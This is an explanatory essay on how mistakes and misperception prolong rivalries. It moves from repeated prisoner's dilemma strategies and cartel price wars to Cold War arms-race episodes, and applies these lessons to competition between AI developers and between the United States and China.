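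Win-stay, lose-shift, which game theorists also call Pavlov, does not depend on who is to blame. A player repeats its last move if it earned 3 or 5 and switches if it earned 0 or 1. After Alder's mistake, Alder has earned 5 and defects again, while Birch has earned 0 and switches to defecting. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperating in the following round.

This strategy does badly against a player that always defects. It cooperates every other round and averages half a point per round, whereas tit-for-tat stops cooperating after the first round and gets 1 point per round from then on. It is also a weak deterrent at these payoffs, because a rival that defects on purpose gets 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of mutual cooperation.

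*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared the three repairs using tournaments, simulations and theoretical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly. This is probably because a contrite player can undo only its own mistakes. If Birch plays plain tit-for-tat and defects by accident, Alder will retaliate, Birch will copy the retaliation, and the alternating defections will begin even if Alder is contrite.

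### Mistaken moves and misread moves

Contrition works because both sides know who made the mistake, but they don't know this when one has misread the other's move. Suppose both developers are contrite and cooperate in round 2, but Birch thinks Alder has defected. Birch retaliates in round 3, believing this is justified. Alder knows it did nothing wrong, sees an unprovoked defection, and retaliates in round 4. Birch has gone back to cooperating by then, so it sees a second unprovoked defection. Because each is sure the other started it, they keep alternating defections as plain tit-for-tat players would.

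The other two repairs don't depend on knowing who was at fault. The table gives the number of rounds with at least one defection after a single error, if both developers use the same strategy and no further errors occur.

| Strategy | After a mistaken move | After a misread move |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | no end | no end |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one defection in three | 3 on average | 2 on average |
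| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | no end |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 2 |

An AI developer's mistaken move can have the same effect as a misread one if the developer doesn't realize its mistake. If an engineer at Alder releases the wrong version of a model, Alder will probably find out and can accept that Birch has a grievance. But suppose Alder tests a model badly and sincerely believes it is safe, while Birch discovers that it has dangerous hacking skills. Birch is right that Alder has fallen below their shared standard, but Alder doesn't know this and regards Birch's response as unprovoked. Contrition cannot help until Alder accepts that its tests were poor. An ambiguous rule has the same effect, because each developer has followed its own reading of the rule.

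Of the five kinds of error Alder and Birch might make, contrition deals reliably only with failures of execution. Generosity can help with all five, but a generous developer also forgives some deliberate cheating.

### Price wars in which nobody cheats

In the examples so far, retaliation continues because somebody has made a mistake. Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) describes firms that punish each other even though none of them has made a mistake and they all know it. The firms belong to a cartel, a group that agrees to keep the price high by producing less than they would in open competition. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls if a firm secretly overproduces, but it also falls if demand is weak.

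The firms therefore settle on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, which outsiders would see as a price war, and then go back to the agreement. A firm that overproduces earns more right away but makes a price war more likely. If price wars are costly enough, the risk outweighs the gain.

As a result, "no firm ever defects from the cartel", and every firm can work out that the others have not. Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. It is rational for firms to take part even though they know that weak demand caused the low price. If they excused a low price because nobody had cheated, cheating would become profitable, and the next low price might well be caused by cheating.

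Axelrod's payoffs can illustrate how much this costs. Suppose a firm earns 3 in a normal period, 1 in a period of price war, and 5 if it overproduces while the others keep to the agreement. When every firm keeps to the agreement, each normal period has a 5 per cent chance that weak demand will set off a price war. If one firm overproduces, the chance rises to 25 per cent. For firms that value future profits as much as present ones, price wars must last at least seven periods to deter cheating. The cartel then spends about a quarter of its time in price wars, on average 7 periods in every 27, even though no firm has cheated.

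A clearer signal would reduce the waste. If honest firms set off a price war 1 per cent of the time and a cheat did so 50 per cent of the time, a price war of three periods would be long enough to deter cheating, and price wars would take up only about 3 per cent of the time. Any inspection system that sometimes raises false alarms involves a similar trade-off.

The firms' beliefs about one another are already true, so there is no misunderstanding to correct. Two AI developers could similarly return to racing after an ambiguous incident even if neither believed the other had cheated, because ignoring such incidents would invite cheating later. Green and Porter also reject the view that price wars show a cartel is failing, since price wars may help sustain it. By the same reasoning, a period of rushed releases would not prove that any developer had cheated.

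The comparison with AI is loose in two ways. The firms in the model all see the same price, so they always agree on whether a price war has begun, whereas Alder and Birch may have different evidence about each other. The firms also know one another's costs, so they can work out that nobody had a reason to cheat. Developers that are unsure what their rivals stand to gain could not be as confident of that.

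### How people behave when mistakes are possible

For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people in a Harvard laboratory play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer sometimes reversed their moves. A player who cooperated gave up some points, and the partner gained more than that. After each round, the pair had a 7 in 8 chance of playing another, so a game lasted about eight rounds on average. Players then changed partners. The computer reversed one move in 8, one in 16, or none, depending on the session, and everyone knew the rate. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but when their partner defected they could not tell whether the partner had meant to.

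The table shows the results when cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost, taken from the last four games of each session.

| Moves reversed | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation right after a partner's first defection | Return to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Noise at the lower rate did not measurably reduce cooperation, as the difference between 78 and 82 per cent is not statistically significant. Doubling the rate reduced cooperation a lot. At both rates, players were much more willing to overlook a first defection than when they knew every defection was deliberate. Many said afterwards that they had attributed the first one to error.

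Fudenberg and colleagues compared the players' moves with twenty possible strategies and estimated how many people used each. When one move in 8 was reversed, only about 7 per cent played tit-for-tat, while 20 per cent waited for two defections in a row before retaliating and another 9 per cent waited for three. The researchers found no evidence that anyone at this error rate used win-stay, lose-shift, which would have earned little. When one move in 16 was reversed, about two thirds of the players waited for two or three defections in a row before retaliating.

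At the higher error rate, people who waited for two defections before retaliating could also expect more points per game (29.7) than those who played tit-for-tat (29.0) or always defected (21.0). A player could have done very slightly better by defecting in the first round and relying on the partner's patience, but hardly anyone tried this. Rivals with more at stake might look harder for ways to exploit such patience.

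Cooperation also depended on the payoffs. With one move in 8 reversed, it fell to 49 per cent when the benefit to the partner was only twice the cost, and to 32 per cent when the benefit was one and a half times the cost. In the latter case, always defecting is the only equilibrium, and it earned more than any other strategy.

Even with the most favourable payoffs, 16 per cent of players at the higher error rate defected in more than 85 per cent of their rounds. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that false beliefs may explain this. Always defecting is the best choice for someone who thinks everyone else always defects, but someone who does this rarely finds out how others would have responded to cooperation. A developer that wrongly believes all its rivals are committed to racing could remain wrong for the same reason.

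Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the experiment in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Unlike AI developers, the players knew exactly how often moves went wrong. A developer that thinks accidents are rare will treat most of them as cheating. The experiment also included only mistaken moves. Players always saw their partner's move correctly, so the results do not show how people cope when they may have misread it.

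### Would an AI race last long enough?

All of these strategies rely on a later round in which to retaliate, so the shorter the game is likely to be, the less a player can safely forgive. With Axelrod's payoffs, generous tit-for-tat can forgive nearly one defection in three and still deter cheating if the game has no foreseeable end. That limit falls to 24 per cent if the game lasts eight rounds on average, and to 11 per cent if it lasts four. When the average is three or fewer, even plain tit-for-tat, which answers every defection with one of its own, can't make a single defection unprofitable. A player that defects for ever after one offence can still deter a rival if the average is above two, but a single accident would end cooperation for good.

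If a round is a model release, AI companies have already played many. But the race may end when one of them builds a system so powerful that the others cannot catch up. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this kind of race. In each round, a developer either pays extra to be safe or is unsafe and moves faster, usually 1.5 times as fast in the paper's examples. Both safe and unsafe developers earn something from the market as they go, and the first to complete all the rounds wins a large prize. A developer that has always been unsafe has a fixed chance of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that has been unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

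In the model, some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others play tit-for-tat, starting out safe and then copying the rival's last move. Developers tend to imitate whoever is doing better, and Han and colleagues calculate how common each strategy becomes in the long run.

When the prize is close, it matters far more than market earnings, so the main result can be calculated from the prize alone. Two safe developers share the prize, and each one's average payoff per round is set at 1. Two unsafe developers also share it but finish 1.5 times as fast, so each gets 1.5 if it avoids disaster. If only one is unsafe, it takes the whole prize, which is worth 3 if it avoids disaster, and the safe one gets nothing. Two safe developers are therefore better off than two unsafe ones if the risk of disaster is above a third. But a developer that is equally likely to meet a safe or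 an unsafe rival averages 0.5 by being safe and 2.25 times its chance of avoiding disaster by being unsafe, so being safe is the better choice only if the risk is above 78 per cent.

For any risk between those two figures, all the developers would be better off if they were all safe, yet unsafe development takes over. Tit-for-tat does not change this, because a tit-for-tat player starts out safe and falls behind an always-unsafe rival in the first round. It then matches the rival's speed but never catches up, and loses the whole prize. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) calculated the outcome for a race of 100 rounds in an earlier version of the work, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*. They found that 81 per cent of developers end up always unsafe when the risk of disaster is 75 per cent, and none do when it is 90 per cent.

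When the prize is far off, reciprocity works much better. In a race of a million rounds, the prize in the model adds only 0.01 to a developer's average earnings per round, while the market is worth 4. Losing the first round to an unsafe rival barely lowers a tit-for-tat player's average earnings, and from the second round on the rival has no advantage over it. Tit-for-tat outperforms constant safety when outsiders seldom detect unsafe work, because a developer that is always safe keeps losing business to an unsafe rival.

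In practice, what happens next depends on how close developers think the prize is, and they may misjudge this. Han and colleagues warn that advertising artificial general intelligence as imminent could speed up the race and reduce precautions. If Birch wrongly believed that Alder was one release away from winning, it would have little reason to wait to find out whether Alder's latest lapse was an accident.

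The model leaves out the kind of noise that undermines tit-for-tat. Developers sometimes choose the wrong strategy to imitate, but they always carry out their moves correctly and copy their rival's last move perfectly. If moves sometimes went wrong, two tit-for-tat developers in a very long race would end up acting unsafely about half the time, as explained earlier. Reciprocity could then keep a long race safe only if developers used a more forgiving version of it, which they could safely do because the race would be long. In a short race there would be fewer accidents, but a developer could not safely forgive them.

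Han and colleagues also assume that the risk of disaster falls on the unsafe developer, although they find that sharing it among the racers doesn't change the result when the prize is close. Adding more developers makes matters worse because at least one is more likely to be always unsafe and win. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, objects more broadly that existing models concentrate on contests that one side wins outright, whereas several advanced AI systems might coexist. If second place were still worth having, the first-round lead would matter less and tit-for-tat would have a better chance even in a short race.

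In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants played a short race game based on this model, with nine rounds expected and a large prize of 100 points for the winner. Players who had just been safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to unsafe after a rival's unsafe move, with race position held constant. People who started unsafe also tended to stay that way. The experimenters found these patterns only after the data failed to support the hypotheses they had registered in advance, and they caution against treating the patterns as causal. The players always knew that a rival's unsafe move was deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have overlooked an accident, as most of the players at Harvard did.

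Retaliation between AI developers also creates a danger that the laboratory games leave out, because a developer that responds to a skipped safety test by skipping its own makes a second risky release. Suppose each unsafe release carries a 2 per cent chance of an irreversible disaster. If Alder and Birch took turns retaliating for twenty rounds, the total risk would reach 33 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent if they recovered as quickly as generous tit-for-tat players do. Other responses, such as demanding compensation or cutting off joint projects, would avoid adding to the danger. Han and colleagues conclude that reciprocity is not enough in a race that is nearly over, and that rewards and sanctions have to come from outside.

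## Did misperception drive earlier arms races?

Models and laboratory games can show how a mistake might start or prolong an arms race, but not whether real governments have behaved that way. For a few episodes of the Second World War and the Cold War, historians can now compare what a government believed about its rival with what was true. Four of these episodes are well known because someone may have been badly wrong, so they cannot show how often arms races begin with an error. But in two of them the government discovered its mistake partway through, and its response gives some idea of how much the mistake had mattered.

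### The German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, feared that Germany had as much as a two-year lead. According to the Nuclear Museum, they assumed that the best German scientists were working on a bomb with the whole of German industry behind them, unless they knew otherwise. This fear spurred the project in the first place, according to *The Physicists in the Basement of the High Castle*, from the US standards agency NIST.

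The Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never organised it into a large industrial programme, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. The United States kept racing Germany for more than two years after Germany had dropped out.

Secrecy helped the mistake persist. Officials guarded the Manhattan Project so closely that they could not tell military intelligence anything about atomic energy, which left intelligence officers unable to judge what Germany was doing. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, eventually set up a mission called Alsos to follow the Allied armies into Europe and find out. The Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014) recounts that the mission captured most of the key German scientists, stores of uranium ore and thousands of research documents. Historians rely on the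 same material.

By late 1944, it was clear that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the project to deter Hitler from using one, and he left before Christmas, as he explains in *Leaving the Bomb Project*. The project continued, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. The war with Japan was still going on, and Rotblat recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

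So a false belief helped to start the programme but was not needed to keep it going. Reassurance could not have prevented the error, because the Allies were at war with Germany and would hardly have believed Hitler if he had denied building a bomb. They were wrong about what Germany could do, but they had good reason to worry when the project began, since even a small chance of Hitler getting the weapon first was terrible.

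### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet news agency TASS announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The first two Sputnik satellites followed that autumn. American intelligence analysts quickly drafted a special estimate, judging that the Soviet missile programme had "an extremely high priority" and might be on a crash basis. A CIA history (1975) treats this estimate as the beginning of the "missile gap" controversy. By August 1958, analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962.

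The forecasts fell sharply in September 1961. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a national estimate that the State Department later published, put the existing Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented. He believed that there had been about 50 in mid-1961 and would be about 250 by mid-1963. Both figures for 1961 were too high. According to a later estimate in the State Department's records, the Soviet Union deployed its first-generation missile on only four launchers, at a single complex. The later estimate put the number of operational launchers in October 1963 at 105 to 120, less than half of what the Air Force had predicted for that summer.

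Soviet leaders had encouraged the error with propaganda that projected great missile strength, and they did all they could to hide the real numbers. Khrushchev admitted years later that the first missile had been "only a symbolic counterthreat", as Weapons and Warfare reports. But deception doesn't fully explain the error. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and came closer to the truth about Soviet ICBMs, apparently because they started from different assumptions. They were not simply more skilled, since they did poorly on Soviet medium-range missiles.

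John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign, even though the director of the CIA had briefed him and his running mate, Lyndon Johnson, on the differing estimates in July. In January 1961, according to Military Wiki, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy reviewed satellite photographs themselves and found no sign of the large Soviet launchers. McNamara said in February that the Soviet Union did not seem to be building ICBMs in large numbers. The gap that did exist favoured the United States.

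Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress the following month to speed up the Polaris missile submarine program and expand production capacity for the Minuteman ICBM. By 1967, the United States had 1,054 ICBMs. If fear of a Soviet lead had been the only reason for the build-up, the build-up should have slowed once that fear had gone.

In a 1968 talking paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the CIA argued that its estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. It blamed the way Soviet missile tests and space flights had impressed analysts, policymakers, legislators and the public. The agency had an obvious interest in spreading the blame. *The Nuclear Seduction* (Schwartz and Derber, 1989) treats the gap as a political device. The gap did give Kennedy a campaign issue, and the Air Force, whose intelligence chief gave the highest figures, stood to receive many of the new missiles.

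McNamara gave a different explanation in a 1967 speech. He said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Because it had to order missiles years in advance, it prepared for what the Soviet Union might build. On this account, American leaders stopped overestimating the existing Soviet force but then overestimated its future size. McNamara was defending his own decisions, but his explanation would account for why satellite photographs did not stop the build-up, since they could not show what the Soviet Union would build later.

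### The Soviet biological weapons programme

On 25 November 1969, the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. It destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and possession of such weapons, and both signed it in April 1972. But the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971.

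Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, along with a testing site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants could start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The whole programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention from 1975, when the convention came into force.

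The United States itself gave Soviet officials reason to think it was cheating too. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After the 1969 announcement, they used a double agent to claim that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The rest of the government did not know, and the National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971. The messages stopped by the middle of that year, only months before the Soviet decision.

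Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and senior scientists in the programme and concluded that the disinformation did not affect the decision to violate the convention, even though this looks like a nearly perfect case of a false belief causing a defection. The Soviet programme dated from 1928, when no other country had one, and Soviet intelligence seems never to have found a site where the supposed American programme could have been operating.

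A history that Leitenberg wrote with Raymond Zilinskas suggests a smaller effect. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports their contention that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the book as calling the deception "a horrendous mistake". By its account, the deception may have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held. The findings are compatible if the false belief influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not whether it broke the treaty.

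Nobody can be very sure of the motives. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who worked in Biopreparat, the nominally civilian part of the programme. The National Defense University points out that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about top-level decisions. Researchers obtained some Central Committee documents in 2006, and none of them mention the disinformation. But they date from 1986 onwards, some fifteen years after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence that the disinformation had no influence.

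Western governments' own misperception was probably more important. They had agreed to drop on-site inspection from the original British draft of the treaty, and for years they had little idea of the scale of the Soviet programme. In October 1989, the director of a major Soviet facility defected to Britain and told them about it. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

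The United States gave up its biological weapons while the Soviet Union continued to build them. The spiral model, in which rivals arm because each mistakes the other's fear for hostility, does not fit this case well. If Western governments had trusted the Soviet Union less, they might have insisted on inspections.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer 83. NATO held the exercise every year, but this time it used new message formats and simulated the steps from normal readiness to general alert. Relations with Moscow were already bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing all 269 people on board, and the United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in western Europe. Some historians believe that Soviet leaders mistakenly thought the exercise was cover for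 a real attack and nearly struck first.

There is good evidence that parts of the Soviet air force went on alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, described the alert in a 1989 memo. State Department historians included the memo in an *Editorial Note* now hosted by the National Security Archive. Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany were ordered to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. If the order applied to all of these divisions, it involved at least 108 aircraft. One squadron asked to fly without its jamming pods because of an unexpected weight problem, and Perroots's analysts inferred that it was loading real weapons in a combination it had never carried before.

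Perroots told his commander that there was not enough evidence to raise the American alert level. American intelligence did not report until December that a Soviet air army's alert had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots later wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known this at the time, so his restraint may have depended on not knowing it.

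The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the White House, investigated in 1990 after reading his memo. It conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials and had little doubt that the Soviets were "genuinely worried". It concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The board also criticised the American analysts who had confidently told the president in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, consider the board's report the strongest evidence that the danger was real.

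But Western officials could give only indirect evidence of what Soviet leaders thought. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* used archives from the former Warsaw Pact countries and found no sign that leaders there expected an attack. East German and Czechoslovak military intelligence correctly described Able Archer as a rehearsal. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported that the alliance was not preparing for war. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, yet at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic business.

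Many accounts blame the supposed panic on RYaN, a KGB project to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. Miles shows that RYaN was still under development. Its designers were arguing over which warning signs to include, from full car parks at government offices to the mass slaughter of livestock, and did not settle the final list of 292 until 1986. Miles also notes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons. It would have been strange to end the alert then if commanders thought the exercise might conceal a real strike. The story of a panic in Moscow comes largely from one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain.

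The State Department first published Perroots's memo in February 2021. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) restated the sceptical case a month later. The department's historians wrote that the Soviet military "unquestionably" reacted differently than it had to earlier exercises, but that its reasons remain unclear. The National Security Archive (2025) has since released a CIA analysis that left open how far the war scare reflected real fear and how far parts of the Soviet state had created or used it for their own ends. The archive also reported that the State Department had quietly removed Perroots's memo and related records from its official history.

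Miles's evidence makes it very unlikely that the Politburo was considering a first strike. It is less conclusive about why the air force commanders armed their aircraft, and a misreading at their level could still have been dangerous. Two senior CIA officials who reviewed Perroots's memo accepted that another officer in his position might have recommended a precautionary American alert, with serious consequences. But that would have been an escalating crisis, which has little bearing on why either side had built its weapons.

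### Plous's perceptual dilemma

A week after the exercise, President Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to do it. He took his own side's peaceful intentions for granted and was puzzled that the Soviets did not. The psychologist Scott Plous thought this kind of mismatch might explain the whole nuclear arms race.

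*The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) defines a perceptual dilemma as a situation in which both sides like mutual arms reductions best, both want above all to avoid disarming while the other arms, and each thinks the other would most like to be the only one armed. The illustrative payoffs below fit this description.

| Outcome for one superpower | What it is really worth to that superpower | What its rival thinks it is worth to that superpower |
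|---|---|---|
| Both reduce their arms | 4 | 3 |
| It arms and its rival reduces | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 1 | 1 |
| It reduces and its rival arms | 0 | 0 |

The middle column shows the real payoffs, which form a trust dilemma. Under these payoffs, each superpower would reduce its arms if it thought the other was more likely than not to do the same. But each believes that its rival has the payoffs in the right-hand column, which form a prisoner's dilemma, and that the rival will therefore arm whatever happens. Seeing no chance of cooperation, each arms to get a payoff of 1 rather than 0, and its rival takes this as confirmation of its own belief.

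From outside, a perceptual dilemma looks exactly like a prisoner's dilemma because both sides arm every time, so Plous had to ask people what they wanted. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed members of the US Senate and a group standing in for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed political declarations from both countries. The two sides' views of the payoffs differed in the way the perceptual dilemma requires. In Plous's 1993 study, members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated what American and Soviet leaders preferred, and their answers also supported the perceptual dilemma.

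Surveys like these are weak evidence of what decision-makers actually prefer. A senator has good reason to claim to prefer mutual disarmament even if the claim is insincere, and public declarations may be insincere for the same reason. Stand-ins for Soviet leaders may not have thought as Soviet leaders did. The Australian and Israeli politicians had less reason to flatter either superpower, but they were guessing. Plous also limits the claim to the later arms race, accepting that the two sides' preferences did resemble a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War.

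If Plous is right about the later period, a superpower could change its rival's mind by showing restraint first. Plous (1987) tested this in a second paper, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, with an experiment that compared two strategies. One matched the other player's moves from the start, while the other cooperated unconditionally for a period before matching. The cooperative opening worked better in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, as one would expect, since a player who really wants an advantage will take it. Plous therefore recommended a clear, time-limited series of disarmament steps, so that a government could stop if its rival did not respond.

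### When the fear was justified

The United States and the Soviet Union may have understood each other reasonably well in the race to build the hydrogen bomb. American leaders believed that if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, it would test it and try to profit from its lead. The psychologist Morton Deutsch, who studied the prisoner's dilemma experimentally, thought they were "probably right". Both sides were tempted to get ahead and afraid of falling behind, and better information would not have removed either motive.

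Other critics doubt that the superpowers were mainly reacting to each other. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs about the Soviet-American rivalry, but granted that each country watched the other's programmes almost desperately. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, dispute the account, popularised by McNamara, that each side's weapons provoke the other's. The Soviet biological weapons programme partly supports them, since it grew after the United States had given up its own.

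Four famous errors cannot show what share of arms races misperception causes, because races between rivals who judged each other correctly would not be among them. No one can know how many missiles Kennedy would have ordered if the estimates had been right from the start. But the German bomb and the missile gap do show that a government can race against a largely imaginary threat, and that learning the truth may not stop the race.

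A unilateral gesture like the one Plous recommended might help show whether a rival is frightened or greedy. The United States made such a gesture in 1969 when it gave up biological weapons without waiting for a treaty, and the Soviet leadership responded by expanding its programme, as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would. But Plous's remedy depends on the gesture being clear, and American agents had been secretly telling Soviet intelligence that this one was a sham.

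## What might the United States and China be misjudging about each other's AI programmes?

For now, researchers can show that a belief about the other country's AI programme rests on thin evidence, but they can seldom show that it is false. Historians could eventually compare the number of Soviet missile launchers with what American officials had feared, but nobody can make such a comparison for AI yet. The Chinese government debates policy behind closed doors, so scholars have to infer its aims from public messaging and successive versions of its rules, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out. American politicians argue more openly, but American companies don't release some of their most capable models.

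### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI too. Both main American parties describe AI as a contest with China. At a May 2025 hearing quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Republican senator Ted Cruz said America "has to beat China in the AI race", and Democratic senator Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

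Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, calls China's race with the United States to superintelligence a dangerous fiction that "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote him and largely agree. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, neither talks nor acts as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

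Much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies, which have privileged information about AI and would profit from lighter regulation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage claiming that the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. Claims about a race could still be true even if they serve the companies' interests, and Rendall and colleagues allow that some of the people who make them probably believe them.

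A government's public position on AI may not match what it is doing. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons while secretly expanding its own programme. A superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which are harder to hide than anthrax, but from outside they would look much like the data centres that serve ordinary customers.

There is also public evidence of real rivalry. The Communist Party's October 2025 recommendations for the five-year plan covering 2026 to 2030 call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in computer chips and other core technologies, and for China to take the lead in applying AI to industry. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to superintelligence in September 2025.

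Together, this evidence suggests that the Chinese government wants to stop depending on American chips and to lead the world in using AI, and that a few Chinese companies want to build AGI. It does not show that the government is running a crash programme to build superintelligence. A country could lead in using AI in factories and hospitals without ever building superintelligence. An American official who reads "commanding heights" as a bid for superintelligence would be right that China is competing but would misjudge which race it has entered.

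Chinese work on safety can also support either an optimistic or a pessimistic reading. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites figures from Concordia AI, a research group that reports on AI safety in China. The monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Yet only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results alongside any release in the past year. The papers are also weak evidence of restraint, since a country can study a danger closely and still rush to build the systems that pose it.

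Even if the American belief is false now, it could become true. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. Americans who had predicted this would then see their prediction confirmed, as each superpower did in Plous's perceptual dilemma.

### How do Chinese analysts read American aims?

Before official talks on AI safety were due to resume in 2026, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Thorbecke attributes this suspicion to Washington's record of citing national security to justify blacklists and export controls. In July, Xi Jinping said the world must keep AI under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

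An article on the website of Tsinghua CISS, an international security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that some dangers from advanced AI cross borders and that no country can manage them alone. It presents China as open to dialogue, but also grants that "no major power wants to fall behind." An institute like this has reason to make China look cooperative to foreigners, so the article is better evidence of the position China wants to present than of what China's leaders would give up.

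American leaders have said so much to support the Chinese suspicion that it is hard to call it a misperception. In September 2026, President Trump said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States would stay ahead of China and everyone else. His administration has said it wants "global AI dominance". A month before Trump's statement, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote about the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals".

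But American policy has not matched the talk of dominance. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government in an all-out race would hardly let its companies sell a rival the means to catch up. A Chinese analyst could conclude that the talk is bluster, or that the sales are a trick to keep China dependent on American chips, and could not tell which from the sales alone.

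Some Americans want a lead for the sake of safety, a motive that is even harder to convey to a rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead on making superintelligence safe, and then oversee an international safety regime. To Beijing, the first stage of this plan would look the same as a bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the second stage would follow, because it would require the government that won the lead to care about safety by then.

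Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expects that without some view of what the other side is doing, leaders in both countries "will understandably assume the worst", namely that the other has given up on safety to build the most powerful system. He thinks self-interest will drive each side's decisions about safety. That is a reason for hope, because a government that tests its models for fear of an accident at home will keep testing them whatever it thinks of its rival. The rival only has to learn about the testing to see that its assumption was wrong.

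### What did DeepSeek's training cost cover?

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. It performed almost as well as the best reasoning model OpenAI had released by then, and anyone could download it. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors doubted that advanced AI would need so many chips. Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

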